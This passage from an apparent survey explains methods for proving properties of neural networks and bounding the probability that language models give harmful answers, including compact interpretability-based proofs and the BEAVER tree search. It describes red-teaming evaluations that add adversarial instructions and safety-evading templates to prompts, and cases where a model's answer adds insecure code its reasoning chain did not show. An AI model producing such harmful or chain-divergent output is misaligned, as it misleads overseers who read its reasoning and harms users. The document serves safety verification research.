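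The condition suits the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, because a language model wrote the weights from a plain-language description and mostly chose small whole numbers or simple binary fractions. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. Running it on all 327,680 inputs took 4.5 seconds and showed that every answer is right. Another network chooses a route for each of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit internet addresses. The researchers reduced these addresses to about a million patterns and checked those in 23 seconds.

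A third network checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid. Running it on all 10¹⁶ possible inputs would take more than 300 years at a million runs a second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead worked out which combinations of partial sums the network's hidden units can reach. There are only 145, and checking them took a tenth of a second.

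## Can knowledge of a model's internals replace trying every input?

Knowing how a model works can replace trying every input, but so far only for very small transformers and for networks built or altered to make a proof possible. A 2026 attempt on a trained language model with 33 million parameters gave no useful guarantee about the whole model.

The proof for the toy model in the first section relied on the fact that a string of three symbols contains at most three b's. For a trained model, someone has to find such facts in the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

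### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to prove that a model reaches some minimum accuracy. (A different Gross wrote the paper on bounded model checking of text.) The proofs are compact, meaning that checking one takes fewer operations than running the model on every input.

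The experiment used 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained from different random seeds to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The models all learned much the same method. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so the number with the most weight usually gets the highest score. For example, on the input 5, 40, 9, 38, 40 gets about 92% of the attention and 38 gets about 8%. An input such as 40, 40, 41, 40 is much harder, because 41 gets only 53% and the three 40s share the rest.

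Two other parts of the model have small effects. One responds to the order of the numbers, and the other is a direct path from the last number to the output.

We can group the inputs by comparing the correct answer's score with that of one wrong answer. Multiplying the correct answer's lead by the total attention weight gives a sum with one term for each number in the input, and this sum is positive exactly when the lead is. If we ignore order, each term depends only on its own number and the last number in the input.

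Take the input 30, 50, 12, 20. Let M, Q, A and B be the terms for 50, 20, 30 and 12. Suppose we have already checked two simpler inputs:

- 30, 50, 30, 20 is correct, so M + Q + 2A > 0.
- 12, 50, 12, 20 is correct, so M + Q + 2B > 0.

Averaging the two inequalities gives M + Q + A + B > 0. The same holds for every other wrong answer, so we know the model is also right on the original input without running it.

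The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these, each with a few possible counts. The proof assumes the least favourable order. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. They also wrote 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, which require less computation. The table gives averages over all 151 models.

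| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved on average, although the models are wrong on only about 13,000. One could run the model on just the unproved inputs to find out which fail.

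For this model, the proof saves little time, because trying every input takes only 17 seconds at a million runs a second. The saving grows with the length of the list. Lists of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, but according to the paper's formula for computation time, the cubic proof would take only about 25 times as long as for lists of four.

All three proofs bound how often the model is wrong. A claim such as "the model never gives out the password" needs a guarantee of 100%, so a compact proof that guarantees only 95% accuracy doesn't establish it.

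### Why small errors empty the bound

The sub-cubic proofs save time by bounding parts of the model separately, using the worst case for each. The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose a correct answer's lead is the sum of 1 − 10y and 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The lead is always 1. But the first part has a minimum of −9, when y is 1, and the second has a minimum of 0, when y is 0, so adding the two minimums gives a lower bound of −9.

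Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by first moving the predictable part of one term into the other. In the example, moving 10y leaves 1 and 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof takes about as much computation but guarantees only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

Explanations of trained models are also never exact. The rule "larger numbers get more attention" describes the attention scores very well, since this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the remaining patterns aren't zero, so a proof that uses only the main one has to bound the effect of the rest.

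When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path, the accuracy they could guarantee depended heavily on how they bounded the remainder. Their best method guaranteed 63.3%, while a cruder one guaranteed 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Suppose a model has 100 unexplained terms, each equal to either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they usually add up to between −2 and 2, but in the worst case they add up to −10. If the correct answer leads by 5 before these terms are added, it is almost certainly safe when the signs are random, but we can't prove it is safe unless we can show that fewer than 75 of the terms are negative.

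Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer adds an error of up to 0.01 and might double any error that reaches it, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, though the actual error may be tiny.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer models. They tried to simplify separately each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention scores. When they assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability alone won't fix the problem, because proving that the errors stay small would still take a long proof.

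They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has since pursued this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average loss without running it on any samples. The networks are untrained and have random weights. More importantly, an estimate can be wrong, so this method cannot rule out a counterexample.

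### Larger networks and other tasks

The models that find the largest number have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a standard transformer that processes each position separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had checked what the MLP does by running it on all 59² = 3,481 inputs.

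Yip and colleagues found that its neurons carry out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. This is largest when c is the correct answer. The important part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for every input at once. Computing the limit takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus 59, instead of their number times 3,481.

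Yip and colleagues test their explanation by requiring the error to be smaller than the area itself. Passing this weak test supports their account of the layer but doesn't by itself prove that the model adds correctly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees of accuracy. Their networks combine two ways of rearranging five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 inputs. Their verifier works as follows:

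1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates how far ahead the correct answer is in the idealised version. Because of a symmetry, the lead is the same for every input.
3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to cancel the lead, the real network must be right on that input.

On this task the verifier was three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks.

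A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, because step 3 compares the idealised version with the real weights. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of these networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a model's mechanism.

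Proofs can cover far more inputs when the property is that part of the input doesn't affect the output. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a fixed piece of text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that the model's output stays the same whatever anyone adds to the text, up to a length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and up to ten added tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible additions, but the algorithm's running time grows only with roughly the cube of the length limit. Stambler and colleagues tested it on a one-layer transformer, though that layer had all the usual components, including an MLP and normalisation.

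### Attempts on language models

A major obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Jason Gross co-wrote, describes how to generate one automatically. A crosscoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal values across many layers as combinations of a limited number of features. The proof follows these features through the model and adds up the errors layer by layer.

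The method assumes that each neuron responds mainly to one feature, and counts the effect of all other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of a neuron's input. Adding a penalty during training raises this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduces the model's activations almost as well.

That still wasn't enough for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The proof gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but its bound for the whole model guarantees nothing.

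*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how much such a description can differ from the model. In one example, a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, but after a small change in wording, the most active features are about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

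Ladner and Althoff define a region around the internal values that different wordings of a sentence produce. A verifier then bounds the largest difference between a layer's actual values and the values the description gives, anywhere in that region. For the language model GPT-2, this bound grows in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also finds larger differences there, so the verifier's imprecision isn't the only cause.

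Training the description with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2's own instability may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

These proofs also begin in the middle of the model. Current verifiers can't follow a region through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new region at each layer. The proofs therefore don't cover every rewording of a prompt.

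*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues "certificates" for models with up to three billion parameters, but these are measurements on recorded prompts, and one GPT-2 experiment used only two. The method copies each block of the model, weights included, into a simpler format and records how closely the copy's outputs match the original's. Andric also proves a theorem about how errors in separate blocks add up. The theorem requires a limit on each block's error for every possible input, and Andric acknowledges that measurements on a set of prompts don't establish one.

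### Changing the model to make it provable

Somani's check of closing quotation marks, described earlier, used a network about the size of GPT-2. Somani first looked for a small circuit in the trained network that did the task by itself. A circuit here is a subset of the network's connections, with all the others set to zero.

The search repeatedly produced circuits that were almost right. On a similar task with square and curly brackets, one circuit answered 247 of 256 new prompts correctly, and the next answered 255 of 256. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but it included all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the network. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the bracket task isn't obviously harder, but the trained network seems to spread it over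 more of its parts.

Somani then constructed a circuit instead of looking for one:

- The network already used simpler attention and activation functions, which a solver can handle more easily.
- Somani removed all 25 normalisation steps, which divide by a quantity that depends on the input.
- Short programs replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads. They decide where to attend from the tokens and their positions.
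- Further training changed only the weights that belong to these two heads. All other weights stayed fixed.

The final steps made the network slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.67 to 25.57. A new search then found a circuit that needs only one of the two program heads. It has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the program head, and from the head to the scores of the two closing marks. Somani verified four properties over the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds:

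| Property | What Somani proved |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same closing mark as a reference program on every prompt. |
| Invariance | Differences that should not matter never change the choice. |
| Necessity | Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts. |
| Robustness | Changing every number in the circuit's final internal vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice. |

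Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts, with and without each connection, is enough to check the first three. Robustness cannot be checked this way because it covers infinitely many vectors. But the circuit computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the weights for the two marks differ by 2, −1 and 3, for example, changing each number by up to 0.01 can reduce one mark's lead over the other by at most 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.06, so a larger lead cannot be reversed. On the most fragile prompt, changes of up to about 0.015 would not alter the circuit's choice.

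These proofs are about the modified network and don't show that the original network used this circuit. Somani had also used the same 1,280 prompts to select and test the earlier circuits, so they provide no evidence about new prompts. A solver found a synthetic input of at most three symbols, outside the domain, on which the claim fails. Somani kept it on record as an example of an input the guarantee doesn't cover.

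A proof about a circuit also leaves out the rest of the network. Before installing the programs, Somani switched off the two attention heads that the search had selected for the quotation task. The network still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do the task. Similarly, if a safety proof shows that one circuit never produces a forbidden output, another part of the network could still produce it.

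Bhattacharjee and colleagues went further and wrote all of the weights in their networks. They certified 12 of their 15 networks on every input in a stated domain. One of these networks finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point on a road map, where each road has a whole-number length from 1 to 5.

The network stores a closeness value for each point, initially 4,096 for the starting point and 0 everywhere else. In each round, it updates each point's value to the largest of the current value and each neighbour's value minus the length of the road between them. Once this update rule has been checked for about 17 million pairs of numbers, a proof by induction extends the result to road maps of every size, provided the network runs for enough rounds.

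The same proof shows where the network fails. The network is right for distances up to 4,096 and reports 4,096 for anything longer. On a straight route made of roads of length 5, its first error should therefore come after 820 roads, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed that it does. They could predict this because they knew exactly what every weight was for, which nobody knows for a trained language model.

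### Translating models into programs

Another approach is to replace the network with something that existing verification tools can handle. The verifier for C-RASP, a language of counting programs, does this by turning each count into a running total. To check whether one program accepts only strings that another accepts, Jiang and colleagues run both on the same string. A model checker then tries to prove, for strings of every length, that the second program accepts whenever the first does. If it doesn't, the model checker can return a string that the first accepts and the second rejects.

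Counterexamples from a model checker help improve the programs. A random search looks for a program that fits a set of example strings, and the model checker compares that program with a specification. If the program doesn't match the specification, the counterexample is added to the examples and the search starts again.

The 300 seconds mentioned earlier was a time limit, and some benchmarks didn't finish within it. The method succeeded on 15 of 18 benchmarks when the task was to find a smaller program equivalent to a given one, and on 11 when it had to satisfy a partial specification as well as fit the examples.

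The verified programs, however, come from examples, not from trained transformers. According to Jiang and colleagues, current translations into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers. Nobody has translated a trained model, so there is no translation error to report. The Transformer Programs in the last section avoid this problem only because their architecture is restricted.

Somani also tried an indirect translation, which involves training a small, simple network to imitate a circuit, then using a solver to check whether a proposed program always agrees with the imitation. A program for counting brackets passed on its entire bounded domain. A program for quotation marks agreed with all the examples used to find it, but the solver found a three-symbol counterexample, `!"!`, for which the circuit output a single quotation mark and the program a double one. A successful check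 applies to the original circuit only if the imitation matches that circuit on every input in the domain.

Weighted automata are another possible target. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a number attached to each transition between them. To find the value of a string, one multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the string and adds up the results. Standard algorithms exist for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

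Agarwal and colleagues propose a translation for one-layer transformers. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which is possible because a weighted average needs only two running totals, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. For example, if two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2, the totals are 4 and 16, and the average is 16/4 = 4. But the weights depend on the last token, which a recurrent network reads only at the end. One solution would be to keep a separate pair of totals for each token in the vocabulary.

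The second step builds a large table with a row for each possible beginning of a string and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model's output exactly on strings up to a chosen length. If the rank is higher than r, the automaton is approximate, and its error on each string is at most the size of the part of the table it leaves out, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length limit, the vocabulary size and r.

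Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real transformer, because the table grows exponentially with the length limit. Building it also requires running the model on longer strings than the guarantee covers. For the two-symbol toy model, a guarantee for all 14 inputs of up to three symbols would require running it on all 254 strings of up to seven.

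## Can all possible answers to one prompt be checked?

A checker can go through every possible answer to a prompt only if the answers are extremely short. For answers of up to about 32 tokens, it can often still account for most of the probability, which can be enough to prove that a bad answer is likely or fairly unlikely.

The checks in the last two sections mostly covered one output per input. A deployed language model usually samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many answers. Like the toy model in the first section, any model that samples from its whole vocabulary has some chance of producing the password on any prompt, so it is more useful to ask how large that chance is.

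### The probability that an answer passes

Take one prompt and an oracle Φ that passes or fails each complete answer. The probability μ(s) of an answer s is the product of its next-token probabilities, including that of the end marker. The probability that the model's answer passes is

P = Σ μ(s), summed over all complete answers s with Φ(s) = pass.

Computing P exactly requires checking every possible answer, and the number of answers grows exponentially with their length, just as the number of prompts does. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁷⁵ sequences of 16 tokens.

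Most of these sequences are nonsense and have almost no probability, while a few answers may account for most of the total probability. A search that starts with the most probable answers can therefore get close to P long before it has checked every sequence.

### How BEAVER searches

Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, stores the answers it has explored in a tree. The root is the empty text, and each branch adds one token. BEAVER repeats the following steps:

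1. Choose the most probable unresolved leaf.
2. If the leaf is a complete answer, run the oracle on it and record whether it passes.
3. Otherwise, run the model once on the prompt followed by the leaf's text. Add a new leaf for each possible next token, with its probability.
4. Update the bounds on P. The lower bound is the total probability of the answers that passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers that failed.

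Suppose a model's first step is to end immediately (probability 0.1), write A (0.7) or write B (0.2). In the table, the oracle judges each complete answer as soon as it appears.

| Run of the model | What we learn | Passed | Failed | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | The empty answer passes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 to 1 |
| On the prompt and A | The model ends here with probability 0.9, and the answer A passes | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 to 1 |
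| On the prompt and B | The model always ends here, and the answer B fails | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 to 0.80 |

The second run shows that 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the probability belongs to passing answers. The remaining 0.07 of the 0.7 belongs to longer answers that begin with A, which may pass or fail.

The bounds are correct after every step, so one can stop at any time. This is because the probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1, and the lower bound treats everything unresolved as failing while the upper bound treats it as passing.

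BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier expanding one text per run can reach this tolerance in fewer runs. Any such verifier must expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε. Always choosing the most probable leaf expands only these texts, because adding a token never makes a text more probable.

This also limits the number of runs. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With ε = 0.001 and answers of at most 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, although there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers. But ε only limits the probability of each unresolved leaf, so the total can still be large. For example, if 1,000 unresolved leaves have a probability of 0.0005 each, half of the total probability is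 unresolved.

To save time and memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens after each run and at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. The upper bound still includes the probability of everything dropped, so the bounds stay correct but may never meet.

When later tokens cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can reject an unfinished text and all its continuations. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a request to list the files in a folder. The oracle rejects any command that contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or the path of the system's password file. Without early rejection, BEAVER stops after eight runs with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. The first run gave `rm` a probability of 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05. Rejecting both immediately saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

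### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each task:

- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five people with their email addresses, then gives a sixth name. The names come from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails. An answer of up to 16 tokens fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from that collection.
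- **Secure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. An answer of up to 32 tokens fails if it matches one of the benchmark's rules for insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model completes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic text. An answer of up to 32 tokens fails if a classifier gives any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

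Every prompt also included instructions designed to make the model misbehave. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if P is at least 0.9 and risky if P is below 0.9. If the bounds on P allow either label, the prompt remains unclassified. The model may therefore fail on a "safe" prompt up to one time in ten.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
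|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 6% of the privacy results, 46% of the secure-code results and 21% of the toxicity results were inconclusive. Proving that a prompt is risky is much easier than proving that it is safe, because a proof of risk needs failing answers with a total probability of just over 0.1, while a proof of safety needs passing answers with a total probability of at least 0.9.

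The privacy results don't necessarily show that the models had memorised the addresses. The five example addresses have the same domain as the sixth person's address, so a model may be able to guess some addresses from the person's name.

Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks with longer answers, when 32 prompts ran at once. Verifying all 300 prompts in a task took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two processors for the largest model.

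Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This verifier's bounds are also correct, but each draw requires generating a full answer, and a repeated answer doesn't tighten the bounds. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than the sampling verifier did, 7.6 times as many for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for secure code. On privacy, the two certified almost the same prompts as risky, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model.

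Much of the large difference on toxicity probably comes from early rejection. When BEAVER finds a toxic beginning, it rules out every answer that starts that way, while the sampling verifier rules out only the answer it sampled.

The factor of 7.6 also depends on requiring certainty. If a tiny chance of error is acceptable, random sampling would identify a very risky prompt quickly. For example, if half of a model's answers to a prompt fail, 20 random answers will contain about ten failures. If the true failure rate were 10%, ten or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples.

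A smaller tolerance settles more prompts but requires many more runs. On secure code with Qwen3-4B, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unsettled prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. Most of the newly settled prompts were safe.

### Answers that follow a reasoning chain

People sometimes judge a model's safety by reading its chain of thought, which is reliable only if the answer follows from the chain. The chain is usually far too long for BEAVER to cover, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and ran BEAVER on the answers the model could give after each one. They used two models, with 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task.

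On toxicity, an answer certified as risky followed 6 of the first model's 103 chains that decided to refuse, and 9 of the second model's 301. The rates were much higher on secure code, where a risky answer followed 11 of the first model's 49 chains that drafted code without a detected flaw, and 80 of the second model's 164.

In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped before the critical line, and the answer added it. A reader of the chain would have missed the flaw, but the models didn't necessarily plan safe code and then write something else.

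BEAVER certified the answers as safe for only 45 of the 103 refusing chains from the first model and one of the 301 from the second. A model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, and BEAVER leaves those with a probability below ε unresolved, even though a person would expect nearly all of them to be harmless.

### What happens to discarded probability

Every method of this kind discards part of the tree. What the result proves depends on whether the discarded probability appears in the bounds.

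LLMChecker, an earlier tool by Gross and colleagues for checking generated text, assigns discarded probability to an end state that doesn't count towards the result. In one test, models continued "The player won because" for five tokens, and the tool measured how often the text leaned towards male terms. For Mistral-7B, the measured figure was 3.65%, and the tree had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

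This figure is exact for the reduced tree but only a lower bound for the full model. At each step, the tool kept the most probable tokens until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. After five steps, the tree may contain as little as 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the total probability, or less where 15 tokens cover less than 80%. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the model never produces the text.

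The same three researchers later corrected this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), which adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, as BEAVER does. They tested a small model that plans the manufacturing steps for a part described by six features. After training on 15% of the parts, the model planned every test part correctly when it always took the most probable token. However, the checker discarded branches that held 9.3% of the model's probability on average.

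They also checked whether each plan shapes a part before refining and finishing it. After training on half of the parts, the model's probability of producing a correctly ordered plan had a lower bound of at least 0.9 on every test part, so the probability of a wrongly ordered plan was at most 0.1. Finding no wrongly ordered plan in the explored tree would not by itself prove such a limit, because a discarded branch could contain one.

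There are only 7,840 possible parts, and checking one takes less than a second. Spieker and colleagues checked only parts held out from training, but running the same check on all 7,840 would take at most about two hours. This would bound the probability of a bad output for every possible input, which is infeasible for a general-purpose language model.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for harmful answers. They first find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless text, then favour branches that are probable and point in this direction. A poorly chosen direction makes the search less effective but can't make the bound wrong, because they calculate the bound by adding up only the actual probabilities of the harmful answers they find.

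In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for bomb ingredients, and the oracle checked its answers for the names of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 5% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. It allowed answers of up to 128 tokens, since proving a lower bound on the probability of harm doesn't require exploring the other answers.

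Nazeri and colleagues never count unexplored branches, so their method can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and gave it about the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, it certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for another, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. The threshold was a 10% failure probability, while Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for far rarer harms.

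A lower bound is also useful for measuring memorisation, because finding one copied passage proves that the model can reproduce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gets a lower bound by adding up the probabilities of the near-copies of a training text that a search finds. The bound is zero if the search drops all the near-copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies this method to books, including *The Da Vinci Code*. With roughly the computation needed for 20 random samples, it recovered some passages that 100,000 samples might not have produced.

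*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called bounded continuation analysis, which assigns discarded probability to an "unknown" state and excludes it from the harm figure. Four models refused all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark when they always chose the most probable token, but their harm figures ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

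These figures are hard to interpret as safety guarantees. In their tests of adaptive attacks, Kapoor and colleagues kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, giving at most 256 continuations. If two tokens cover 80% of the probability at every step, the 256 continuations cover only 17% of the total probability. A low figure may mean that the harmful answers are outside this set. The judge also receives only the first eight tokens of an answer, which will rarely be enough to tell whether the rest is harmful.

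The figure still helps testers decide which prompts to examine. Kapoor and colleagues built 540 prompts per model from 18 templates for getting around safety training, then sampled 100 full answers to each prompt. Prompts with a higher harm figure tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73. For each request, using the template with the highest figure produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing a template at random.

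| Method | Longest answers in the tests | Where discarded probability goes | What the result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | 32 tokens | Into the upper bound on passing | That a prompt is risky or that it is safe |
| Spieker and colleagues | 20 tokens | Into the upper bound on passing | That a prompt is risky or that it is safe |
| LLMChecker | 10 tokens | Into an end state that the result leaves out | That an event has at least a certain probability |
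| Nazeri and colleagues | 128 tokens | Nowhere | That harm has at least a certain probability |
| Bounded continuation analysis | 8 tokens in the attack tests | Into an "unknown" state that the result leaves out | That beginnings a judge calls harmful have at least a certain probability |

### Longer answers and other settings

Length is the main obstacle to proving safety. Suppose a model always has two equally probable next tokens and never ends its answer within ten tokens. After ten tokens there are 1,024 possible texts, each with a probability just below 0.001. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would stop there with its bounds still at 0 and 1. Predictable text is much easier to check. If each token of a 32-token answer has a probability of 0.99, that answer accounts for 72% of the total probability and takes only 32 runs to find.

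Limiting the length of answers makes the problem manageable, but the result then covers only the text before the cutoff. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the maximum length as complete. With a 32-token limit, the oracle passes an answer if its first 32 tokens are harmless, even if the model would have written something toxic afterwards.

For full-length answers, statistical estimates are currently more practical than checking every answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more with so many samples.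 If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 10,000 harmless answers.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with about 500 samples. The estimate is right on average but isn't a bound. It will be too low if the sample happens to miss some kind of harmful answer.

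Any result also applies only to one way of choosing tokens. BEAVER's main results are for temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable tokens more probable. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, a rerun at temperature 1 certified 53 prompts as safe and left 144 unresolved. At temperature 0.7, with sampling limited to a small set of likely tokens, 189 were certified safe and nine were unresolved. When the model always took the most probable token, each prompt had only one answer, so none were unresolved. A developer who controls the deployed system can check the model at the setting it uses, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose another setting.

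All these tree searches need the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on a model that returns only text. The software can return slightly different probabilities when a test is repeated, and this changed between three and six of the 300 verdicts when Wadhwa and colleagues reran theirs. BEAVER's bounds are correct for the probabilities it receives, but the deployed model's may differ slightly. The verdicts can also be wrong if the oracle makes mistakes.

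### From one prompt to many

A result for one prompt doesn't apply to a reworded version. Wadhwa and colleagues extended their results by sampling prompts from a defined collection. For secure code, they combined each of 32 programming requests with 128 sets of adversarial instructions, giving 4,096 prompts, then verified 300 drawn at random.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 97 of the 300 prompts as risky. This gives a 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) of 27.1% to 37.9% for the share of certifiably risky prompts in the whole collection. If the true share were below 27.1%, a random draw of 300 would contain 97 or more such prompts at most 2.5% of the time. The verdict on each prompt is proven, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from generalizing from the sample to the collection.

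The upper end of this interval limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. Some of the 146 open prompts may be risky too, so the true share of risky prompts could be anywhere between 27% and about 85%, the upper limit if all the open prompts are counted as risky.

For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the secure-code prompts were risky, at 95% confidence. The lower limit for toxicity prompts ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

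For collections this small, the statistical step isn't strictly necessary. At the average speed in these experiments, verifying all 4,096 secure-code prompts for one model would take a little over five hours. Sampling is necessary when a collection combines so many requests, instructions and wordings that nobody can verify every prompt.

Either way, the guarantee covers only prompts from the chosen collection. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a prompt can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

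## How are learned controllers checked over continuous inputs and many steps?

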